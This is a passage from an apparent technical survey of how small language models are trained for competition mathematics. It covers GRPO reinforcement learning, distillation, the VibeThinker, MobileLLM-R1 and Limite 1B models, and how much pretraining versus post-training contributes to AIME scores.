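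The same training signal also favours style over mathematics. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, found that the gap between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities was on average 3.5 times as large at style words as at mathematical ones. Much of the training in ordinary on-policy distillation therefore goes towards making the student sound like the teacher. Fang and colleagues instead set the strength of each adjustment by how far the student's own post-training had moved it from its base model, and kept the adjustment only where the teacher's signal had the same direction as that shift. Across five teacher-student pairs, with students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the average score on six mathematics tests by 7.8 to 10.4 points over the ordinary method.

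## Reinforcement learning after tuning

The strongest small models learn first from a teacher's solutions, then from their own through reinforcement learning with checked answers. VibeThinker-1.5B had both kinds of training and scored 80.3% on the 2024 AIME. Of the 1.5B models above that learned only from a teacher, the best scored 61.6%.

### One training step

Most developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem, it works like this:

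1. The model writes a group of solutions, often 8 or 16. It picks tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program extracts the final answers and compares them with the key. A careful checker converts both to symbolic form, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. Each solution gets a score relative to its group, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), where r is its own reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.
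4. Training makes every token in a solution with a positive score more likely and every token in a solution with a negative score less likely, in proportion to the score.

Suppose a model tries the divisibility problem above eight times and two of its solutions reach the correct answer, 266. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct solution gets a score of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58, so the eight scores add up to zero.

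The method also limits how far one step can move the model. For each token, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A),

where ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clip(ρ) moves ρ back to the edge of the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε if it has left it. If ε is 0.2, a token in a correct solution that started with a probability of 0.30 brings no further gain once it reaches 0.36.

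One limit of this kind of training, described in *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026), is that the reward depends only on the final answer, so every token in a solution gets the same score. A model that computes 1000 × 4/15 ≈ 266.7 and happens to round down to the correct answer gets the same reward as one that works through the remainders. If one wrong step out of twenty leads to a wrong answer, all twenty are penalized. Sound steps should appear more often in correct solutions, so training still favors them on average, but it needs many samples.

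### Problems that teach the model nothing

The other limit is that a group with no correct solution contributes nothing to the update, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every score is 0. A group in which all eight solutions are correct also contributes nothing, because no solution is better than the average.

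Groups in which all eight attempts fail are common. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups. At 1%, they fail in 92%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which failed all 480 of its attempts at AIME problems, would have produced 60 groups of eight with only zero scores. A model like that needs easier problems or a teacher before it can start reinforcement learning on AIME problems.

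The developers of the VibeThinker models, at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo, go further and give most weight to problems that the model solves about half the time. If p is the share of correct solutions in a group, they measure its distance from one half as

D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

and multiply every score in the group by exp(−λD). A larger λ concentrates training more sharply on the middle, and λ = 0 gives ordinary GRPO. The table uses λ = 5 for illustration.

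| Correct out of 8 | Score of a correct solution | Score of a wrong solution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.21 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.52 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.52 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0.03 |

The argument for the weighting is that a model has most to learn where its success is most uncertain. The drawback is that it cuts the score for a lone correct solution, which is the largest score in ordinary GRPO, from +2.65 to +0.54. Cai and colleagues cite work that recommends the opposite because, unless rare correct solutions get enough emphasis, training only refines what the model already does well.

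### How much it adds to supervised tuning

Yoshihara, Yamaguchi and Inoue (2025), in *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs*, measured the effect of each stage separately. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a teacher model, and tuned it for ten passes over solutions to 7,900 hard problems. They then ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning with groups of eight and a reward that also favoured short solutions. The table shows average scores over 64 attempts per problem, in percent. A dash means they did not report a score.

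| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2 | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| More supervised tuning | 79.6 | 26.0 | 22.1 |
| More supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

On MATH-500, supervised tuning added 1.4 points and reinforcement learning added another 4.3. These gains don't show that reinforcement learning is three times as useful, because the starting model had already learned from about 800,000 long solutions and the 1.4 points measure only what another 7,900 added. There is also no MATH-500 score for reinforcement learning without the extra tuning, and it might have gained just as much that way.

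Neither stage made a clear difference on the AIME. All the changes are under 2 points, and the sampling noise is up to about 1 point even with 64 attempts per problem. The 14-billion-parameter version gained slightly more, going from 63.3% to 65.2% and then 66.0% on the 2024 AIME. Yoshihara and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning is for improving accuracy and that reinforcement learning mainly shortens solutions. That fits their 14-billion model, whose AIME 2024 solutions shrank from about 10,300 tokens to 7,900 in the second stage, but it fits the 1.5-billion model less well, since most of that model's gain on MATH-500 came from reinforcement learning.

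In a problem-by-problem comparison, the 14-billion-parameter model gained most on problems it had solved between 10% and 80% of the time, and barely improved on the hardest ones. This is expected from the scoring formula, because on the hardest problems the model rarely produces a correct solution to reinforce.

### Longer training at 1.5 billion parameters

Several groups have trained the same distilled model for much longer than fifty steps, and its AIME scores did rise. The best known result is DeepScaleR, from the University of California, Berkeley. Its training took about 3,800 GPU hours and cost about $4,500. It started with a low limit on solution length and raised the limit in stages.

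In *Enhancing Math Reasoning in Small-sized LLMs via Preview Difficulty-Aware Intervention*, Di and JoyJiaoW (2025) continued training an intermediate version of DeepScaleR. They sorted 40,000 competition problems into two difficulty levels and trained on one level after the other, with a different length limit for each.

The table shows single-attempt scores in percent. Every model except VibeThinker-1.5B started from the distilled model in the top row. The row for Di and JoyJiaoW comes from their own paper, and the rest come from *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the report on VibeThinker-1.5B. Other reports give slightly different scores for some of these models.

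| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.5 | 22.7 | 82.9 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 31.5 | 87.8 |
| ProRL | 48.1 | 33.3 | 91.9 |
| FastCuRL-v3 | 49.6 | 34.4 | 90.5 |
| Di and JoyJiaoW's model | 50.0 | – | 89.2 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 80.3 | 74.4 | 95.0 |

DeepScaleR's gain of about 15 points on the 2024 AIME comes from reinforcement learning alone, because nothing else changed. Di and JoyJiaoW continued the training on sorted problems and gained another 7 points, or two problems. They didn't run a control with unsorted problems, so the gain may come from the extra training rather than the sorting.

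An independent test found that DeepScaleR gained about 6 points on the 2024 AIME instead of 15. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these models in a set-up where three copies of a model answer a question and three more revise the answers. DeepScaleR scored 28.8% and its starting model 23.0%. All the scores in this test are low, probably because the set-up cut long solutions short or handicapped the models in some other way. The starting model got only 69.9% on MATH-500, compared with 82.9% in the table.

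Pulici and colleagues also tested four models that had been through lighter training from the same starting point. None was distinguishable from the starting model on the average of five tests. When they repeated DeepScaleR's training with its original data but changed only a small set of added parameters, the average rose by 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 for DeepScaleR itself. Small amounts of reinforcement learning therefore do little for a distilled model of this size, which agrees with the AIME results of Yoshihara and colleagues.

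### VibeThinker-1.5B

Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B in November 2025. It started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that scored 6.7% on the 2024 AIME and 4.3% on the 2025 AIME. VibeThinker's developers designed the supervised stage to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, and made variety the goal of that stage.

Two hypothetical versions of a model illustrate why variety might matter. Version A always solves half of the training problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 is 50%. Version B solves every problem 40% of the time, so its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@8 is 98%. A developer would normally keep version A, but reinforcement learning would have nothing to learn from it, since every group of answers is all right or all wrong. Version B produces a mixed group on nearly every problem.

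The training had these steps:

1. The developers tuned the base model on worked solutions, mostly from public datasets, and saved copies of it along the way.
2. They tested each copy on four sets of problems, in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and kept the copy with the highest pass@k in each subject.
3. They averaged the parameters of the four copies to make a single model.
4. They ran reinforcement learning on mathematics with the weighting described above, first with a limit of 16,000 tokens per solution and then with 32,000. They finished with reinforcement learning on programming.

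The resulting model scored 80.3% on the 2024 AIME, 74.4% on the 2025 AIME and 50.4% on the 2025 HMMT, where the base model had scored 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8%, 70.0% and 41.7%. The two training stages took about 3,900 GPU hours, which Xu and colleagues say cost $7,800. That figure excludes pretraining the base model and producing the teachers' solutions, which account for much of the model's ability.

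### VibeThinker-3B

The 3-billion-parameter model followed in June 2026, with the same general plan and more stages. It started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming.

1. **Data.** The developers took problems with trustworthy answers and rewrote them into new ones. Strong teacher models solved each new problem several times, and the most common answer became the key. The developers kept several different correct solutions per problem.
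2. **Broad tuning.** The model trained for five passes on all of this material, which covered mathematics, programming, science, conversation and following instructions.
3. **Hard tuning.** It trained for two more passes on a harder part of the set. The developers dropped solutions shorter than 5,000 tokens, along with problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in fewer than six of eight attempts. In both rounds of tuning, they again merged the copies with the most varied correct solutions.
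4. **Reinforcement learning.** There were three stages, on mathematics, then programming, then science. Before each one, the developers removed every problem that the model always or never solved.
5. **Self-distillation.** They collected correct solutions from the versions saved after each of the three stages and tuned one model on them. They favoured solutions to which that model still gave a fairly low probability, because it had more to learn from them.
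6. **Instruction training.** A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints, such as the format or the number of items in a list.

The mathematics stage ended with a phase that shortened the solutions. A correct solution earned between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on how its length compared with the lengths of the other correct solutions in its group. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, one with 10,000 tokens and the other with 20,000. Their rewards become 1.2 and 0.8. The mean reward is still 0.25, but the short solution now scores +2.14 and the long one +1.24. Without the length adjustment, both would have scored +1.73. Wrong solutions still earn 0, however short they are.

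Xu and colleagues also stopped raising the length limit in stages, which had helped the 1.5-billion model. A short limit at the start damaged the 3-billion model's long solutions, and the model never fully recovered, so they used a single limit of 64,000 tokens. They suspect that the 1.5-billion model's long solutions contained a lot of useless text, which the short limit removed, and that the better-tuned 3-billion model's solutions contained less.

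The table compares the model's mathematics scores, in percent, with those of larger models. IMO-AnswerBench is a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each with a checkable answer.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 84.0 | 73.8 | 48.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 21 | 90.2 | 76.7 | 61.9 |
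| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 94.2 | 90.2 | 78.3 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 76.4 |
| VibeThinker-3B, choosing among 32 solutions | 3 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 80.6 |

IMO-AnswerBench separates these models better than the AIME, where the top three score within about one problem of each other. VibeThinker-3B beats Qwen3.5-4B by almost 28 points on IMO-AnswerBench.

For the bottom row, the model writes 32 solutions to each problem, lists five important claims from each, and tries to refute them. A solution's weight is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with one refuted claim has 0.8⁵ = 0.33 times the weight of a solution with none. The method picks the answer with the largest total weight. The gain over a single attempt shows that the model can distinguish some of its good solutions from its bad ones, but the method uses more than 32 times as much text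 per problem.

### Which stage deserves the credit

Neither report gives the model's AIME score after supervised tuning and before reinforcement learning, so how much each contributed is unknown. VibeThinker-1.5B's score at that point can be roughly estimated in two ways. NVIDIA's two models of the same size reached 55.5% and 61.6% on the 2024 AIME through supervised tuning alone. If reinforcement learning added about 15 points, as it did for DeepScaleR, the tuned model would have scored about 65%. On either estimate, about two thirds or more of the rise from 6.7% to 80.3% came from training on the teachers' solutions. Both estimates are guesses, since the starting models and data were different, and a model tuned for variety may gain more from reinforcement learning than DeepScaleR did.

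The share due to the quality of the teachers' data is even harder to estimate because the reports don't name the teachers. In the OpenThoughts experiments, the choice of teacher and problems changed a student's score a good deal, so a better teacher could explain part of VibeThinker's lead over other small models.

Several of the more original ideas also lack a controlled test. The reports don't compare the weighted method with ordinary GRPO from the same starting point, or a model merged for variety with one chosen for pass@1. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Sebastian Raschka makes the same complaint about the 3-billion-parameter model, since readers can't tell how much of its gain came from the weighting, the shortening phase, self-distillation or the synthetic data. He also notes that the report gives no total for GPU hours or cost. Comparing the two models doesn't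 isolate the effect of size either, because they also differ in base model, data and training stages.

### New ability or sharper use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The dispute resembles the one over instruction tuning, but there is more reason to expect only a gain in reliability from reinforcement learning, because the model learns only from solutions it wrote itself.

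Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning at pass@k, with k up to 1,024. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others from that collection and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
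|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After reinforcement learning, pass@1 on Omni-MATH nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by 5 points. The model became much better at solving a problem in one attempt, but it solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts. Five other algorithms gave similar results at 150 steps. On the 2024 AIME, the model without reinforcement learning solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a version trained with it solved 19, all of them among the 23.

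With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, lucky guesses could account for many of these successes. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems whose answers the model could guess without reasoning, then read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Excluding one unclear case, the untrained model had at least one sound solution to five of six problems, so most of its rare successes in this small sample were not lucky guesses.

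They also tested a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, whose pass@k was well above its base model's at every k. They conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning methods do not. Their mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, but they cite a study by Dang and colleagues in which pass@k fell in the same way for Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K.

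Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, reply that sharpening can produce new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, so it will probably fail all 128 times if it tries 128 times. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, and the model solves the problem about one time in six even though it was never rewarded for solving it.

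They tested this with four artificial systems of algebra, one of them based on a Rubik's cube. The models trained only on exercises with a single operation, then tried problems with two to five. Accuracy on the longer problems followed the product of the accuracies on the single steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96, and some problems went from practically unsolvable to solvable. Other skills got worse, which would explain the falling pass@256 in the table. The exercises test whether a model can chain known operations, but not whether it can find the idea that an AIME problem needs, and hints suggest that small models most often get stuck on finding that idea.

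Part of the disagreement is about how low a success rate must be to count as inability. Wang, Li and colleagues treat 0.24% as inability. But a model with that rate has a 46% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024, so Yue and colleagues would often count the problem as one the model could already solve. Either way, anyone who gives a small model only one attempt would benefit from an increase from 0.24% to 17%.

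Excluding lucky guesses may also change the conclusion. According to *Learning from Less* (2026), Wen and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and find that by this measure reinforcement learning does expand what a model can do.

Longer training is another possible answer, and the one most relevant to small models. NVIDIA trained ProRL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table above, with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, and argues that this let it solve problems that were out of reach before. However, ProRL scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, which is lower than NVIDIA's own distilled models of the same size scored without any reinforcement learning.

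Cai and colleagues largely accept the sharpening argument and try to overcome the limit it implies with a few solutions from a teacher. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 solutions to every training problem from each model to find which problems it could solve. They then tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems, 10 that it had rarely solved and 10 that it had never solved, and ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

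Averaged over MATH-500 and two years of the AIME, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The result partly supports both sides, because the model learned to solve new problems but had seen a teacher's solutions first. It also suggests that a very small contribution from the teacher can be enough if it comes at the right place.

VibeThinker's developers made the same assumption. They tuned for pass@k because they expected it to limit what reinforcement learning could then achieve, and they measured it throughout supervised tuning to choose which checkpoints to keep. Publishing pass@k from just before and just after reinforcement learning, on problems released after the training data was collected, would show whether reinforcement learning changed that limit in a small model that scores 80% or more on the AIME.

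## What the starting model contributes

Post-training raised VibeThinker-1.5B's score on the 2024 AIME from 6.7% to 80.3% without changing its size or its pretraining. VibeThinker started from a Qwen model, as did OpenThinker3 and AgentMath-1.7B. Other base models of the same size improve less with the same training, so this result doesn't show that good enough tuning can bring any small model level with much larger ones.

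### What "tuning alone" means

Tuning alone closes the gap if post-training can raise a given small base model's scores to those of larger models. A developer may use any amount of supervised tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning, but may not enlarge the base model, pretrain it further or switch to another.

The claim that tuning alone is enough depends on four premises:

1. Some small models match much larger ones on competition problems.
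2. Their base models scored close to zero, so pretraining contributed little.
3. The same post-training would work about as well on any other base model of that size.
4. Post-training and pretraining are distinct enough for a gain to belong clearly to one of them.

Some small models do match larger ones, at least on the AIME. On the 2026 exam, Limite 1B and VibeThinker-3B scored about the same as Qwen3.6-27B. Each of the other premises has problems.

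### Similar AIME scores, different base models

Almost every small base model scores close to zero on the AIME, so measuring how much mathematics these models have learned requires easier tests. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested base models of similar size using the same prompts, with four worked examples for MATH-500 and eight for GSM8K. The scores are percentages.

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
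|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.5 | 5.2 | 39.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 | 11.6 | 31.8 |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 0.9 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 31.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 38.5 | 76.2 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about 19 times as many MATH-500 problems as Llama-3.2-1B. On the 2024 AIME, their ordinary instruction-tuned versions scored 2.5% and 1.1%, so the two models would look almost equally weak from the AIME scores alone. A base model's near-zero AIME score is therefore poor evidence that pretraining contributed little.

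### What size and compute buy before tuning

Some of the differences between base models come from how much computation went into them. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* measures this effect with the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and read up to 300 billion tokens of general text. The researchers tested saved versions from different points in pretraining on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. They estimated the compute C as 6 × parameters × tokens and fitted the formula

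−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α,

where E is the part of the failure rate that more compute does not reduce, and α determines how quickly the rest shrinks.

For a single attempt at GSM8K, E is about 2 and α about 0.12. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the second term by only a quarter. Even with unlimited compute, the predicted score would be e⁻², or about 14%.

On GSM8K, E falls to about zero by 100 attempts, so with enough compute a model would eventually solve every problem at least once. On MATH, E is still about 0.45 at 10,000 attempts, which limits the predicted score to 64%. But when the model gets thousands of attempts, compute helps more on MATH, the harder test, because α is 0.58 there, compared with 0.38 on GSM8K. At that rate, ten times as much compute removes about three quarters of the remaining term.

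A second version of the formula has separate terms for parameters and tokens. Training on more text shrinks only the token term, so a model of fixed size gains less and less from it. To get the most from a given amount of compute, a developer has to increase both parameters and tokens.

These curves describe one family of models, all trained on the same general text, and training on other text gives very different results. By the same estimate, MobileLLM-R1-950M used about as much pretraining compute as the largest Pythia model, but its base version solved 61.6% of GSM8K, far above the predicted 14% limit. Some of the difference arises because the Pythia evaluation sampled at a temperature of 1, which lowers single-attempt scores. But the difference is probably too large for sampling alone to explain, and the choice of pretraining text probably matters more.

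### The same reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They used GRPO on problems from MATH, with 16 solutions per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens.

Qwen improved substantially on tests from GSM8K to olympiad problems, and its correct solutions gradually got longer. Llama improved only slightly on some tests and got worse on GSM8K. It learned to write a boxed answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

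The researchers then trained the Llama model on more mathematical text before reinforcement learning. This stage is called mid-training because it comes between pretraining and post-training. It uses the same next-token procedure as pretraining on a narrower choice of text. In trials with 20 billion tokens each, they found that:

- mathematical web pages that a language model had cleaned up made reinforcement learning much more effective, while another filtered collection of mathematical pages barely helped and left the model repeating itself;
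- replacing a tenth of the web text with problems and long solutions helped further, but reinforcement learning became unstable;
- replacing a tenth with problems and short solutions helped only when the mixture also included a little general instruction data.

They also extended one run to 100 billion tokens. The versions saved at 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion version did better after it. Even the easier tests can therefore miss part of what pretraining contributes.

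To make the final models, called OctoThinker, Wang and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes on 200 billion tokens, nearly three quarters of them from cleaned mathematical web pages. They added 20 billion tokens, 30% of them from problems with solutions. The table shows scores in percent, before any reinforcement learning, for the version trained on both short and long solutions.

| Starting model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
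|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 42.4 | 4.6 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5 | 64.4 | 7.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 20.8 | 42.6 |

After mid-training, the 1-billion-parameter model solved more of MATH-500 than the original 8-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, it was still 13 points behind.

After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker that had seen long solutions did about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two versions did slightly worse. This is strong evidence that the choice of base model matters even among models of the same size. The models had the same size and the same reinforcement learning, but Llama caught up with Qwen only after 220 billion tokens of further training.

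The evidence is weaker on what Llama had lacked. Wang and colleagues chose the problem sets for the last 20 billion tokens partly because the problems resembled the tests, and one set, OpenMathInstruct-2, was developed from the GSM8K and MATH training problems. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice on similar problems. The tests did not include the AIME. The results are still consistent with the finding that tuning on ten worked solutions helped Qwen base models far more than Llama ones.

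### MobileLLM-R1 and the same solutions for every model

MobileLLM-R1 is a family of models from Meta with 140, 360 and 950 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026 as evidence that small reasoning models do not need enormous amounts of pretraining text. Meta trained the models on 4.2 trillion tokens, drawn from about 2 trillion tokens of public data, while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion.

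The researchers built small probe sets of mathematics, code and general knowledge, then estimated how training on each dataset would change a model's loss on all three. They gave more weight to the datasets they expected to help most. The share of OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, rose from 7% in the first half of pretraining to 23% in the second.

General text was still more than half of the mixture. When Zhao and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, removing the general educational web pages hurt performance the most, even in mathematics. They also found that code data improved mathematics more than mathematics data improved code.

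MobileLLM-R1, with 950 million parameters, scored 15.5% on the 2024 AIME. OLMo-2-1B, with 1.48 billion, scored 0.6%, and SmolLM2-1.7B scored 0.3%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of pretraining, because MobileLLM-R1 had also trained on 6.2 million long solutions in mathematics, science and code, while the other two had only ordinary instruction tuning.

Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test by tuning all the models on those 6.2 million solutions for one pass. The table shows the scores in percent.

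| Model | Parameters (billions) | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1-360M | 0.36 | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.48 | 53.0 | 58.8 |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 0.95 | 57.8 | 68.5 |

OLMo-2-1B scored 19.2% on MATH-500 as released. After tuning on the long solutions, it scored within 5 points of MobileLLM-R1-950M on MATH, so most of the original difference between these two models probably came from post-training. The starting model mattered more in other comparisons. MobileLLM-R1-950M scored 16 points higher than SmolLM2-1.7B despite being little more than half its size, and one of the two 360-million-parameter models scored almost four times as high as the other.

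Weak base models can therefore gain a lot from millions of long solutions, and the failure of reinforcement learning on Llama doesn't show that all tuning would fail. Zhao and colleagues published no AIME scores for the retuned rival models, so the test doesn't show whether the gains extend to competition problems.

### More pretraining, then identical tuning

The models in these comparisons differ in ways other than their pretraining text, such as their architecture and the number of tokens they were trained on. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, removed most of these differences by comparing versions of one model from different points in pretraining. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical web text, and kept 14 versions trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Each version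 then went through the same supervised tuning on worked solutions and the same reinforcement learning on about 25,000 problems.

Versions with a lower pretraining loss improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it. The rate of improvement rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Additional pretraining therefore gave the model a better start and helped it improve faster in later training.

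The same pattern appeared in a much larger set of experiments on chess, where training takes little enough compute to try many combinations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but did much less for pass@16. Additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning with the same compute. When total compute was small, the best split used nearly all of it for pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

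The mathematics experiment is the most direct evidence that base models are not interchangeable, because only the amount of pretraining varied. It tested one model size on GSM8K, MATH and similar problems, so how large the effect is on the AIME is unknown.

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether more tuning can make up for weak pretraining. They pretrained models of 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. They trained one model only on general text, and for the others 20% of the tokens were problems with reasoned answers. They then tuned all the models on 4.8 million reasoning examples.

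The model without early reasoning data did not catch up with the others, even with more tuning data. Their lead grew at each stage of post-training and reached 19% on the hardest tests. Adding tuning data of mixed quality lowered mathematics scores by about 5% on average.

Quantity may partly explain this result. The early reasoning data was a fifth of 1 trillion tokens, or 200 billion, while 4.8 million examples of up to 32,000 tokens each total at most about 154 billion. The models given early reasoning data were therefore trained on much more of it overall, and a developer with enough good solutions might close more of the gap than Akter and colleagues did.

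### Limite 1B before and after post-training

Limite 1B is the smallest model to score above 90% on the AIME in any of these comparisons. The company Paradigma trained it from scratch on about 237 billion tokens chosen for mathematics (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026, *Limite 1B*). Of that text, 46% was problems with solutions, 19% was synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and dialogues, and 35% was filtered web pages.

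The network has 48 layers, compared with 22 in MobileLLM-R1-950M. The network's developers expected more operations in sequence to help with difficult mathematics. They didn't publish a comparison with a shallower model trained on the same text, so the effect of depth is uncertain.

The base model solved 60.7% of MATH-500 and 80.5% of GSM8K. On the 2026 AIME, it scored 3.3% with an ordinary prompt and 16.9% when the prompt ended with a marker that starts long reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base of VibeThinker-1.5B, scored 35.4% on MATH-500 before the ten-example experiment. The prompts and scoring differed, but those differences probably don't explain the whole 25-point gap.

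Post-training had five main parts:

1. **Distillation.** The model learned from 5.5 million solutions by VibeThinker-3B, matching the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest tokens at each position.
2. **Preference training.** It trained on pairs of solutions, the better one by Qwen3-32B and the worse one by Qwen3-0.6B.
3. **Two runs of reinforcement learning.** The developers used problems that the model solved some of the time.
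4. **Targeted tuning.** Two short rounds of supervised tuning concentrated on areas of mathematics where the model was still weak.
5. **A last run of reinforcement learning.** A second network estimated the chance of success at each point in a solution, so different tokens could receive different scores.

The table shows the scores after each part, in percent. Every solution had the same limit of about 127,000 tokens. BeyondAIME is a set of harder problems from ByteDance.

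| After | AIME 2026 | BeyondAIME | Average tokens per AIME solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 81.8 | 59.4 | 24,200 |
| Preference training | 91.3 | 66.0 | 32,800 |
| First reinforcement learning | 88.5 | 66.0 | 19,500 |
| Second reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 65.3 | 18,400 |
| Targeted tuning | 91.4 | 72.4 | 21,100 |
| Third reinforcement learning | 94.0 | 74.3 | 29,900 |

Distillation accounts for most of the increase on the AIME, from 16.9% to 81.8%. With a high enough token limit, the model scored 91.3% before any reinforcement learning. The first two runs of reinforcement learning mostly shortened its solutions. But under a limit of about 61,000 tokens, which the preference-trained model often reached before finishing, the first run raised scores by 4 points on the AIME and 13 on BeyondAIME. Later stages mattered more on the harder problems.

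Measured in AIME points, at least four fifths of the final 94.01% came after pretraining. But points are a poor measure of the base model's contribution, because distillation might have added far fewer if the base model had not already been able to solve most of MATH-500. Applying the same post-training to another 1-billion-parameter base model, such as Llama-3.2-1B, would show how much of the 94% depended on the starting model, but nobody has published that experiment.

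Limite's specialised pretraining left gaps in its knowledge. When someone asked it to explain photosynthesis in simple terms, it answered that a cell divides into two cells, which can each divide again. Its developers say it may also struggle with knowledge of the mathematical literature. It scored 25.1% on a set of questions from recent research papers, compared with 31.6% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B and 56.7% for GLM 5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

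### Where pretraining ends and tuning begins

Tuning and pretraining are hard to separate for models like Limite. Limite's distillation set has 5.5 million solutions averaging about 4,700 tokens, for a total of 26 billion tokens, equal to 11% of the text used in pretraining. If the 46% share holds for the text actually used, pretraining had already included about 109 billion tokens of problems with solutions, more than four times as much as distillation.

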